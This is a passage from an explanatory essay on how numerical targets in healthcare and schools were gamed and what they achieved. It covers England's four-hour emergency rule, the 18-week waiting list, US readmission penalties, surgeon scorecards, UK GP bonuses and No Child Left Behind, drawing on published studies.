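
From December 2004 hospitals also had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95 percent in November 2010. By 2011 a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, while it earned $140 on average for treating a patient. Departments installed software that tracked every patient by the minute. One medical student wrote that a patient's name lit up after three hours, and that half an hour later managers began to appear who cared only that the patient left the department.

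*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Its graph of how long patients stayed has a huge spike just before four hours, which is absent from a graph for a large American hospital.

The rule applied to all of England at once, and nobody had systematically recorded emergency waits before it began, so the researchers had no unaffected region or earlier period to compare with. Instead, they estimated the rule's effects from the spike, using *bunching*, a technique economists developed to study how people adjust their incomes to tax thresholds.

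The first stage estimates how long patients would have stayed without the limit. Gruber and colleagues counted departures in ten-minute intervals, excluded patients who left between 180 and 400 minutes after arrival, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. Within the excluded range, the curve estimates how many patients would have left in each interval without the 240-minute limit. More patients than estimated left just before the limit, and fewer left after it. The researchers ended the excluded range at 400 minutes because this makes the surplus before the limit equal the shortfall after it.

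Based on a comparison of the real departures with the curve, the target shortened the average stay by 7 minutes for all patients and by 21 minutes for those who left within the gap. Among patients who left before the limit only because of the target, the average stay fell by 59 minutes.

The second stage estimates how the target changed treatment. Doctors admit an unusually large share of the patients who leave just before four hours, partly because the target makes some patients leave earlier, and those who would have stayed longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that three-quarters of the patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then without the target, and that doctors would have admitted 35 percent of them. The remaining quarter would have stayed longer, and doctors would have admitted 45 percent of those. If the target didn't change admission decisions, the expected share is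 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 45, or 37.5 percent. If doctors actually admit 42 percent, the target caused the other 4.5 percentage points by changing those decisions.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the real result for admissions was very close. Gruber and colleagues made the same calculation for tests, payments and deaths.

| Outcome for patients leaving in the fourth hour | Estimated effect of the target | Relative change |
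|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a ward | +4.6 points | +12% |
| Tests in the emergency department | +0.1 per patient | +5% |
| Government payments for inpatient care, over 30 days | +$126 per patient | +5% |
| Died within 30 days | −0.4 points | −14% |
| Died within a year | slightly smaller than at 30 days | −3% |

Hospitals seem to have made many of the extra admissions just to stop the clock. The government paid them for an inpatient each time, yet the extra admissions led to no measurable increase in procedures or nights in hospital. This gaming cost taxpayers money, but the same rule appears to have saved about one life for every 250 patients who left in the fourth hour. The relative effect shrinks from 14 percent after a month to 3 percent after a year mainly because many more people die over the longer period, with or without the target. The drop does not mean that most of the people saved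 died soon afterwards.

Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved these patients, so Gruber and colleagues looked for groups in which waits and admissions did not change together. Patients with more dangerous diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting but no larger rise in admissions, and their death rates fell most. When wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much as at other times. Both patterns suggest that the shorter waits saved the lives. Cautiously assuming that the benefit lasts only one year, they estimate the cost at $43,000 per year of life gained, just above the range of $28,000 to $42,000 that British authorities use to judge value for money.

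The researchers could only partly test the assumptions behind these results. One assumption is that the target made no difference to patients who left within three hours. This would be wrong if staff neglected quick cases to deal with late ones. In the data, a backlog of patients close to the limit delayed some new arrivals, but only those who were likely to stay more than three hours.

Another assumption is that the patients whom staff hurried through were like those who still overran. If staff had hurried the people most likely to survive, deaths among patients who left before the four-hour mark would look low even if speed made no difference. The two groups were of similar age and equally likely to have come by ambulance, and the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories. But age, sex, medical history and arrival by ambulance together explain only 6 percent of the variation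 in deaths. A low figure is normal for a rare event, but the comparison could have missed differences in how ill people were on the day. Staff had little opportunity to choose whom to hurry, though, because in a typical hour only three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit, and about as many doctors were on duty.

The estimate also covers only what would happen if the government dropped the limit while hospitals kept the staff and software they had acquired since 2004. The effect of the whole policy could be larger or smaller. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a crude target can advance the underlying goal while people are visibly gaming it.

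### Falsified times and cancelled appointments

Gruber and colleagues also checked whether staff had recorded false times. Accurate times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and by this test hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of visits. Records from the early years of the regime were less reliable. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from inspections, audits and parliamentary hearings, much of which national statistics could not have revealed.

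Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Their reported performance improved sharply once the target counted towards star ratings. But inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times, and in some places the number of recorded responses spiked at eight minutes and then suddenly dropped. Some services classified fewer than a tenth of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than half, so their results were hardly comparable. A survey of emergency department patients found that far fewer had left within four hours than the hospitals reported.

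In the most serious example, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments without falsifying records, by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its own incident reports showed that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood thought the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort to what is measured, and the waiting-time figures did not show the harm. Studies that judge quality by death rates cannot detect blindness, so their reassuring results could hold even if many such harms occurred. A collection of bad cases also can't show how common such cases were.

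### Mid Staffordshire

The worst known case was at Stafford Hospital in the Midlands, part of the Mid Staffordshire trust. Between 2005 and early 2009, staff left patients in soiled bedding, placed food and water out of their reach and ignored their calls for help. Receptionists without medical training decided how urgently new emergency patients needed attention. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013.

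The four-hour rule contributed directly to the poor care at Stafford Hospital. Nurses in the emergency department worked in fear of missing the target. One of them, Helene Donnelly, testified that senior nurses had told staff to falsify waiting times. Staff also moved patients into a poorly monitored assessment unit to stop the clock. But the trust was also cutting about 150 posts to save £10 million while it applied for foundation status, which would give it more independence. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the trust's leaders had pursued waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and foundation status at the expense of acceptable care. Every other emergency department in England worked under the same rule, and few failed so badly, so the target can't be the whole explanation. It seems to have been most dangerous in a hospital that was already short of staff and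 whose managers did not want to hear bad news.

Relatives of the patients did most to expose the neglect. Julie Bailey, whose mother died at the hospital in 2007, founded a campaign group that pressed for an inquiry. Statistics published in 2007 showed an unusually high death rate at the trust, but its managers blamed errors in recording diagnoses. The trust obtained foundation status in February 2008. The health regulator began to investigate a month later and published its findings in March 2009, about four years after the start of the poor care that Francis examined.

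Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly. The figures came from a draft of the regulator's report and did not appear in the final version. They are the difference between the number of patients who died and the number a statistical model predicted from patients' ages, diagnoses and other recorded details. Bad care can produce such a difference, but so can chance, or records that make patients look healthier than they are. Statisticians disagreed about how far to trust the model, and Francis concluded that nobody could infer a particular number of avoidable deaths from it. The evidence of neglect came from witnesses and medical records, so it does not depend on that number.

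Stafford is consistent with the finding that the four-hour rule reduced deaths on average, because average deaths across 184 departments can fall even when care in one of them is disastrous. The study's data also begin two years after the scandal broke.

### The 18-week standard and removals from the list

Hospitals now have to meet a broader target for planned care, which covers the whole wait from referral to the start of treatment. At least 92 percent of patients on the list should have waited no more than 18 weeks. Waits reached a record low in 2010, but hospitals have not met the standard since 2016 (Watson and Fisher, 2025, *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*). About 65 percent of waits were within 18 weeks in October 2026 (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*). The government has promised to restore the standard by 2029. The Health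 Foundation, a research charity, expects that if recent trends continue, treating 92 percent of patients will take 35 weeks by then, not 18. The targets of the early 2000s came with budgets that grew by about 5 percent a year after inflation. The later record suggests that a target can do little when patient numbers grow faster than the capacity to treat them.

The government also set an interim goal of 65 percent for March 2026. Shortly before the deadline, the Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026) described a "last minute scramble" to reach it. The health minister Karin Smyth later told Parliament that the NHS had met the goal, according to Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026). Evans, a health spokesman for the opposition, objected that hospitals had removed more than 350,000 cases from the list in a single month, and that the list began to grow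 again within weeks.

His complaint concerned *unreported removals*, cases that disappear from the list although no hospital has reported them as complete. Statisticians can find their number only by subtraction:

unreported removals = list at the start of the month + new referrals − completed cases − list at the end of the month

The waiting list shrank by about 30,000 in May 2025, even though hospitals completed 86 cases for every 100 new referrals. Watson and Fisher calculated that unreported removals had averaged about 245,000 a month, or 3 percent of the list, over the previous two financial years. Without these removals, the list would have continued to grow.

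Many of these removals result from *validation*, in which staff check whether each person on the list still needs to be there. The government paid providers £33 for each case closed above an agreed baseline, and these payments came to £32.5 million in the year to March 2026, according to ministers' answers collected in a letter from the opposition's chief health spokesman (Andrew, 2026). During a validation drive between April and June 2025, hospitals made about 250,000 more removals than in the same months of 2024. Critics accused ministers of massaging the figures.

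NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) offers a fairly strong defence. Unreported removals made up 17 percent of all removals before the pandemic and have made up 14 percent since 2021. Some occur because a hospital recorded a finished treatment too late for the monthly return, and others because a patient was on the list twice or never came to a first appointment. Where staff recorded a reason in 2025, it was the start of treatment in 49 percent of cases, almost the same share as for completed cases that hospitals reported normally. But staff recorded a reason for only 113,000 removals.

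The national health body also matched removals to hospital records and found that at least 73 percent of the unreported ones in 2025 involved an appointment or admission. Unreported removals totalled 2.07 million between April and November 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. If the same share applies, up to about 560,000 involved no recorded care. The real number is probably lower, because some care can't be matched to a particular case. Some patients with recorded care may also have left the list while they still needed an operation, because an appointment doesn't always include treatment.

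The two sides are partly answering different questions. Unreported removals have long kept the list smaller than it would otherwise be, so they cast doubt on the recent improvement only to the extent that they have increased. A Sky News analysis, republished by Vibe 107.6 as *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, attributed 17 percent of the list's change of direction to unreported removals and the rest to clinical work. If that is right, most of the improvement is real, but the official figures exaggerate it.

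The Office for Statistics Regulation found in *NHS England’s Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026) that the waiting-time statistics still met official standards, but it asked for a much clearer account of unreported removals. The health department says it does not hold a central count of the cases that validation removes. It also has not published how many patients hospitals removed by mistake, or how many later had to rejoin the list. Propper and colleagues studied the same practice almost twenty years earlier, and they also had no information on what happened to removed patients.

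## Penalties and bonuses for the quality of medical care

Some health systems have also tried to reward the quality of treatment. This is harder than rewarding short waits, because the patients who do worst are often those who were already the sickest. The most closely studied attempt is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the United States. Since October 2012, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. Researchers have almost complete records of these patients, yet they disagree about whether the cuts prevented readmissions and whether they caused deaths.

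### How the penalty works

The proxy is the share of patients who are readmitted to any hospital within 30 days of discharge, for almost any reason. Medicare pays hospitals by the stay, so a hospital that sent patients home too early or without clear instructions was paid again when they came back. *Mandated report* (2018), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, says that unnecessary stays also expose old people to infections, medication errors, bedsores and muscle loss. MedPAC recommended penalties in 2008, and Congress enacted them in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act.

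A return to hospital doesn't always mean the care was bad, though. Some patients come back because they are very ill, and readmitting them may save their lives. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, cite estimates that only 11 to 27 percent of readmissions are preventable. About two-thirds of readmissions happen more than a week after discharge, when the outcome depends more on the patient and on other doctors than on the hospital.

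The program began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It added chronic lung disease and hip and knee replacements in 2014, and heart bypass surgery in 2016. In an *Online Appendix* (2020) to his study of the program, the economist Atul Gupta sets out the formula, which amounts to

penalty rate = sum over conditions of (r − 1, if above zero) × (the condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments)

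Here r is the hospital's readmission rate over three years divided by the rate expected at an average hospital with similar patients. Medicare applies the penalty rate to its basic payments for all inpatients, including those with other conditions.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart-failure patients a year for $10,000 each. An average hospital would readmit 20 of them within 30 days, and this one readmits 22, so r is 1.1. The hospital loses 10 percent of its $1 million in heart-failure payments, or $100,000. That is $50,000 for each of the two extra readmissions, five times the price of a stay. The multiple is larger where readmissions are rarer. MedPAC puts it at almost 5 for heart failure and more than 20 for hip and knee replacements. A hospital can't use good results on one condition to offset bad results on another.

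Penalties were first capped at 1 percent of a hospital's basic payments, and the cap has been 3 percent since October 2014. In 2018 Medicare penalized 81 percent of hospitals by an average of $217,000 each. The penalties totaled 0.3 percent of hospitals' Medicare payments.

### Did the penalties reduce readmissions?

Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), most of them at the federal health department, examined 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. They compared readmission rates for the three original conditions with rates for conditions that carried no penalty, adjusting for patients' ages and illnesses. The rate fell from 21.5 to 17.8 percent for the targeted conditions and from 15.3 to 13.1 percent for the others. For the targeted conditions, it fell by 0.017 percentage points a month before the law passed, by 0.103 points a month from then until the penalties began, and hardly at all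 afterwards.

Hospitals could have produced some of the fall in readmissions by keeping returning patients "under observation", which does not count as a readmission even if the patient spends a night in a hospital bed. Observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6 to 4.7 percent for the targeted conditions. Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016), in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, objected that this rise was more than half the size of the fall in readmissions. But observation stays had been rising almost as fast before the law, and the hospitals where they grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most. MedPAC found a similar rise among people who had not recently been in hospital, and noted that Medicare's auditors had started challenging short admissions in 2010. Relabelling probably explains only a small part of the fall.

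A change to a billing form explains more. Until the end of 2010, a hospital could list only nine or ten diagnoses on an electronic claim. From January 2011, most hospitals used a new format with room for 25. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found that 81 percent of admissions had nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010, and that 70 percent had eleven or more two months later. Because patients now looked sicker on paper, their expected readmission rate rose, and the adjusted rate fell even if as many of them came back.

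Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. This reduced the estimated fall beyond the earlier trend, between the law's passage and the first penalties, by 48 percent, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year. Ibrahim and colleagues had attributed 63 percent of the fall to changes in coding, according to Advisory Board (2019). This could happen without anyone cheating, because the formula depended on paperwork that Medicare itself had changed for unrelated reasons.

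That left a real fall of about 1.35 points over 30 months, and Ody and colleagues tested whether it was larger where penalties applied. They used two comparison groups, other conditions at the same hospitals and the same three conditions at small rural hospitals exempt from the program. The targeted conditions improved more than the other conditions in percentage points, because they started with higher readmission rates and had more room to fall, but no more as a proportion of those rates. Zuckerman's falls of 3.7 and 2.2 points, for example, are much closer as proportions of the starting rates, at 17 and 14 percent. Ody and colleagues concluded that the program either did nothing or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed.

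MedPAC's unadjusted figures are harder to dismiss, because recording extra diagnoses can't change them. Between 2010 and 2016, unadjusted readmission rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, but by only 0.7 for conditions outside the program. The difference is too large to come from higher starting rates alone, but it could still reflect changes in who was admitted to hospital. Medical Xpress' *Study offers alternative explanation for much-heralded decline in hospital readmission rates* (2019) describes Harvard research suggesting that readmissions fell because admissions of all kinds were falling.

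Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compares hospitals rather than illnesses. Hospitals with high readmission rates in 2006 and 2007 had much more reason to expect a penalty, so he compares how their rates changed once the program began with how other hospitals' rates changed. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses. He estimates that facing a penalty lowered readmission rates by 3.5 points for heart attacks, 2.8 for pneumonia and 1.0 for heart failure.

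This method assumes that, without the penalties, hospitals with high and low initial rates would have followed parallel paths. Ziedan and Kaestner found that, for heart attacks and heart failure, the paths were already diverging before the penalties, in some cases by 2008. The penalty is zero when r is at most 1 and grows steadily above that, so if larger penalties make hospitals try harder, a graph of later readmissions against r should bend at 1. Ziedan and Kaestner proposed this as an alternative test and found little sign of a bend.

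Their test does not need parallel paths, but it can miss a response shared by hospitals on both sides of the threshold. A hospital with a ratio of 0.99 escaped the penalty one year but could easily incur it the next, so it too had reason to respond. Finding little effect at the threshold is therefore compatible with the systemwide improvement that Ody and colleagues thought possible. Readmissions fell, and the program probably contributed, but no study has found a group of hospitals that resembled the penalized ones and had no reason to react.

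### Did fewer readmissions mean more deaths?

Deaths are a good independent check because hospitals can't reclassify them. A 2017 study of 115,000 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals raised the first concern. It found that the risk-adjusted share who died within 30 days had risen from 7.2 to 8.6 percent, according to HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates*.

Wadhera and colleagues (2018; reposted by the HIV advocacy group NATAP as *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care*, 2018) then examined 8.3 million Medicare hospital stays from April 2005 to March 2015. Because they had no unaffected patients for comparison, they divided the decade into four 30-month periods, two before the law and two after, and checked whether deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster from one period to the next once the program existed.

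| Change in death rate from the previous period, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law passed | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

If the program caused the faster rise in deaths among heart failure and pneumonia patients, it may have killed about 10,000 people in five years. The increase was concentrated among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning them away. Hospitals may also have shifted effort from survival to readmissions, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, because Medicare attached up to 10 to 15 times as much money to readmissions. Yet when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of *admission*, which includes deaths in hospital, they found no significant association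 between the start of the penalties and mortality for any of the three conditions.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, used nearly the same records, for 2006 to 2014, and found no evidence of harm. They plotted adjusted monthly death rates and tested whether the slope changed in April 2010 or October 2012. The slope for deaths after discharge did not change significantly for any condition.

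For heart failure, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Khera and colleagues estimate that the slope steepened by 0.006 points a month after the law passed, with a margin of error from −0.002 to 0.015. The top of that range would raise the average over the next 30 months by about 0.22 points, which is the excess that Wadhera and colleagues found. So Khera's test could not exclude the harm that Wadhera reported. But Khera and colleagues also found that heart-failure deaths had begun to climb as early as 2007. Wadhera's method would show a steady climb from that year as an acceleration of up to 0.1 points, even if nothing changed in 2010, because its first comparison captures only part of the climb.

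The pneumonia results do contradict each other. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths were stable before the law, while Khera and colleagues found that they were already rising. The studies adjusted for patients' illnesses in different ways. Because the program's effect is measured against the earlier trend, they also disagree about that effect.

Some deaths may have moved from the hospital to the home. Deaths in hospital had been falling for years, and discharging dying patients earlier would lower deaths in hospital and raise deaths at home. Khera's figures for heart failure don't fit this explanation well, because deaths in hospital almost stopped falling after the law passed, when a shift to deaths at home should have made them fall faster.

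MedPAC found that death rates in hospital and after discharge, combined and adjusted for how sick patients were, fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016. Hospitals that reduced readmissions most also tended to reduce deaths, though only slightly. But the unadjusted death rate for heart failure rose, so the fall in the adjusted rate depends on how much sicker those patients had become. MedPAC argues that much of the increase in severity was real, because heart-failure admissions per person fell by 14 percent as doctors treated milder cases outside hospital. The longer lists of recorded diagnoses that made readmission rates look better may have had the same effect on these adjusted death rates.

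The evidence on heart attacks is more encouraging. Gupta found that the penalty reduced deaths, and his appendix shows that hospitals at risk of a penalty made greater use of angioplasty and coronary care units. However, an earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reports that hospitals also became much less likely to admit returning patients who could trigger a penalty, though no less likely to admit other returning patients. Better care explained only 55 to 60 percent of the fall in readmissions. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that the change in admissions harmed the patients it affected, although deaths fell on average.

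The program's flaws have been corrected slowly and only in part. Hospitals with many poor patients had higher readmission rates from the start, and MedPAC proposed in 2013 to compare them with similar hospitals. Medicare began doing so in October 2018. MedPAC also proposed removing the penalty multiplier, but Congress had not acted by 2018. The program has continued to grow. Allzone's *IPPS Proposed Rule* describes a proposal for fiscal year 2026 to count patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare. According to AHA, the hospitals' trade association, the rule for 2027 adds readmissions after sepsis, with an extra year before they affect payment.

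### Public scores for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for both hospitals and individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania soon followed. The rates carried no fine, but a surgeon's reputation depended on them. Publishing them appeared to work, as Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41 percent in three years.

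Surgeons can lower the death rate among their patients by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Risk adjustment removes the incentive to refuse them only if it accounts for every risk the surgeon can see. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

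Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) measured the consequences in *Is More Information Better?*, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so surgeons could not improve this measure by turning patients away.

Patients chosen for bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states, as one would expect if surgeons were avoiding difficult cases. More heart-attack patients had surgery, but the extra operations went mainly to the less sick. Patients and hospitals became better matched, which was a benefit, but overall treatment cost more and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the scores had reduced welfare, at least in the short run. Their data end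 only a few years after the scores were first published, so they can't show whether better surgery later made up for the harm.

### Bonuses for British family doctors

In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to about a quarter of family practices' income depend on well over a hundred indicators. Most of these covered routine care for long-term illness, such as checking blood pressure or controlling cholesterol. The government had budgeted for practices to earn about 75 percent of the available points in the first year, but they earned more than 90 percent.

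Ryan and colleagues (2016) looked for an effect on deaths. Because the scheme covered the whole country, they compared Britain with a group of other rich countries without one, weighted to match British death rates before 2004. By 2010, deaths from the targeted illnesses were lower than in the comparison group by 3.68 per 100,000 people a year, with a margin of error from 8.16 fewer to 0.80 more. In a country of about 60 million, the central estimate would mean roughly 2,200 fewer deaths a year, but the range includes zero, so the scheme may have had no effect. A large benefit is unlikely, partly because care for these illnesses was already improving before the bonuses began.

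In 2014 the government withdrew some of the bonuses, which made it possible to test the effect of removing them. Minchin and colleagues (2018) followed 2,819 English practices from 2010 to 2017, comparing 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them. Recorded performance dropped immediately on all 12 and hardly changed on the six. Lifestyle advice for people with high blood pressure fell the most, by 62 percentage points. Thyroid function testing in patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points, and recorded control of cholesterol in patients with heart disease fell by 11.

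The way these records are made helps to distinguish changes in care from changes in paperwork. Advice appears in a patient's file only if someone enters it, so doctors may have kept giving it without recording it after the bonus ended, or may have recorded very brief conversations as advice while the bonus was paid. Laboratory results enter the file automatically, so the drop in thyroid tests means that fewer patients were tested and that the bonus had been paying for some real care. The cholesterol figure is less clear, because a patient who isn't tested can't count as having controlled cholesterol. Minchin and colleagues did not measure whether patients' health suffered.

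## School test scores

Doctors' own records gave only weak evidence of whether bonuses made British patients healthier. The effects of school targets in the United States are easier to check, because the federal government has for decades tested samples of pupils without rewarding or penalizing their schools for the results. This testing began before the country's largest attempt to govern schools by numerical targets.

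That attempt was the No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001 and President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. It required states to test public-school pupils in reading and math every year from grade 3 to grade 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, and at least once in grades 10 to 12. The proxy was the share of pupils who reached a pass mark, which each state set. Every school, and groups within it such as Hispanic pupils or children from poor families, had to make "adequate yearly progress" towards a pass rate of 100 percent by 2014. A school that received federal aid for poor pupils and kept falling short faced escalating sanctions. It had to let children transfer elsewhere, and could eventually lose its staff or be completely reorganized.

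### Results on a test without stakes

Pass rates rose in most states after No Child Left Behind took effect, but states could make their tests easier, and teachers could drill pupils on expected questions. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) therefore used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as an independent check. This federal test covers a broad range of skills and isn't tied to any state's curriculum. Schools and states face no consequences for their NAEP results, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for the test or keep weak pupils away.

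The law covered the whole country at once, which left no untouched states for comparison. But about half the states already had similar systems of their own, so the law changed much less there. Dee and Jacob projected each group's earlier trend forward and compared how far later scores departed from it:

effect by 2007 = extra jump when the law took effect + 5 × extra growth per year

"Extra" means beyond the change in states that already had such a system. If scores in the newly covered states jumped by 3 points more than in those states and then grew by 0.8 points a year more (invented numbers), the effect after five years of that growth would be 7 points.

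| NAEP test | Estimated effect by 2007 |
|---|---|
| Math, grade 4 | +7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations |
| Math, grade 8 | +0.10 standard deviations, not statistically significant |
| Reading, grade 4 | smaller than in math, and not distinguishable from zero |
| Reading, grade 8 | none detected, with little earlier data |
| Science, grades 4 and 8 | none detected |

A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 59th. The fourth-grade gain in math was larger for poor children, but strong pupils benefited too. In eighth grade, the gain was clearer among low-scoring pupils than in the average for all pupils.

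The method works only if nothing else around 2002 affected the two groups of states differently. Dee and Jacob checked poverty, household income, preschool attendance and several other possibilities, and found no pattern that would explain the results. They trust the reading estimate less because reading scores had moved erratically before the law.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) estimates that the law raised spending by nearly $600 per pupil, which federal money did not cover. Some of the gain in math may have come from the extra money rather than from the pressure to raise scores. By the paper's rough calculation, the pupils' higher future earnings would still be worth at least twice the cost.

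### Score inflation

A test samples a small part of a subject. Thirty questions can represent all of arithmetic only if teachers don't concentrate on those thirty. *Score inflation* is a gain on the rewarded test that does not appear on other tests of the same subject.

Daniel Koretz, a testing specialist at Harvard, has spent much of his career measuring how much test scores rise without a matching gain in learning. In 1991 he and his colleagues described a large urban district that had replaced one standardized test with another. The average third-grade math score fell by about half a school year with the switch, then recovered within four years. When the researchers gave some pupils the old test, they scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Pupils had improved on the test their teachers were preparing them for, but there was no sign that they knew more math.

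Chicago had a similar problem after it attached consequences to a standardized test in 1996. Scores on that test rose, but Jacob found in an earlier study that younger pupils made no comparable gains on a state exam without stakes. This can happen without cheating, when schools shift effort within a subject toward the material on the high-stakes test. Rising state pass rates are therefore weak evidence of learning until another test confirms them. NAEP confirmed a gain in fourth-grade math but not in reading.

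### Detecting cheating in Chicago

Some teachers cheated. Under the 1996 policy, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and threatened to close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 also had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used every test answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000 to look for classrooms with two kinds of evidence of cheating.

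One was a sudden gain that did not last. If a teacher corrects the answer sheets, scores jump this year and sag the next, because the children have learned nothing extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same grade and subject, and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

If a class ranks at 0.97 this year and its pupils fall to 0.05 next year, it scores 1.84, close to the maximum of 2. A class that a talented teacher brings to 0.97 scores only 1.10 if its pupils rank at 0.60 the next year.

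The other kind of evidence came from the pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical consecutive answers least likely to occur by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall and whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions. They then checked whether pupils had got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

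In honest classrooms, the two kinds of evidence are almost unrelated. If that were true everywhere, only 0.25 percent of classrooms would fall in the top 5 percent on both. On a typical part of the test, 1.1 percent did, more than four times as many. From excesses like this, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

The method misses most moderate cheating. When the researchers tested it by changing three answers on the real answer sheets of a quarter of a class, it caught only 4 percent of cases. It rarely flags good teachers, though. In 2002 the city let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official exam. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading on the official exam, twice the city average, but on the retest the gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with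 large gains and normal answers kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the second. The city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the *Chicago Maroon*, a student newspaper.

Cheating rose after 1996 in low-scoring classrooms, where the new penalties were a real threat, but not in the others. It rose even though Chicago did not carry out its threat against any elementary school during those years. But cheating can't explain most of the city's improvement. According to an earlier version of the estimate, reported by the *Chicago Reporter*, cheating occurred in about 2 percent of classrooms and accounted for no more than a tenth of the rise in scores.

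### Pupils and subjects that did not count

A pass rate changes only when a pupil crosses the pass mark. A child who improves from far below the mark to just below it does not raise the rate, and neither does one who was always going to pass. Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press report in which one teacher recalled, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Staff then crossed off those who would pass anyway and concentrated on the rest.

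Test scores in Chicago fit this account. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that middle-scoring pupils improved noticeably in reading and math after both the 1996 policy and the federal law, while the weakest pupils did not. Nationally, however, Dee and Jacob found some of the largest math gains at the 10th percentile, well below most states' pass marks, so schools evidently did not abandon their weakest pupils everywhere. Chicago may have differed because many of its pupils were so far behind that no realistic amount of help would have enabled them to pass.

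Schools also moved time between subjects, as the multitask model predicts. Dee and Jacob estimate that the law led elementary schools to spend about 45 more minutes a week on math and English. Total time on the four core subjects did not increase, so the minutes came from science and social studies. Most of the added time went to English, where Dee and Jacob found no reliable improvement. Science scores did not measurably fall. Judging by test scores, then, moving the time did little good or harm. NAEP science scores don't measure what children lost in history, art or music, and studies disagree about how much time schools took from the arts. Teachers reported that pupils had become more engaged, contrary to what many critics expected.

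### College and earnings

Parents and governments care about test scores largely because they expect them to matter later in life. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) tested this by linking school records for more than a million American children to tax records. They estimated how much each teacher raised pupils' scores beyond what the pupils' earlier results predicted. Children taught for one year by a teacher who was one standard deviation better on this measure earned about 1.3 percent more at age 28 and were more likely to attend college. The economist Jesse Rothstein argued that the estimates partly reflect differences between the pupils each teacher receives, which Chetty and his colleagues dispute.

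The teachers in that study mostly worked before the district judged them by their pupils' scores. The link between scores and adult earnings could weaken once the district judges teachers this way, for the reason Goodhart gave.

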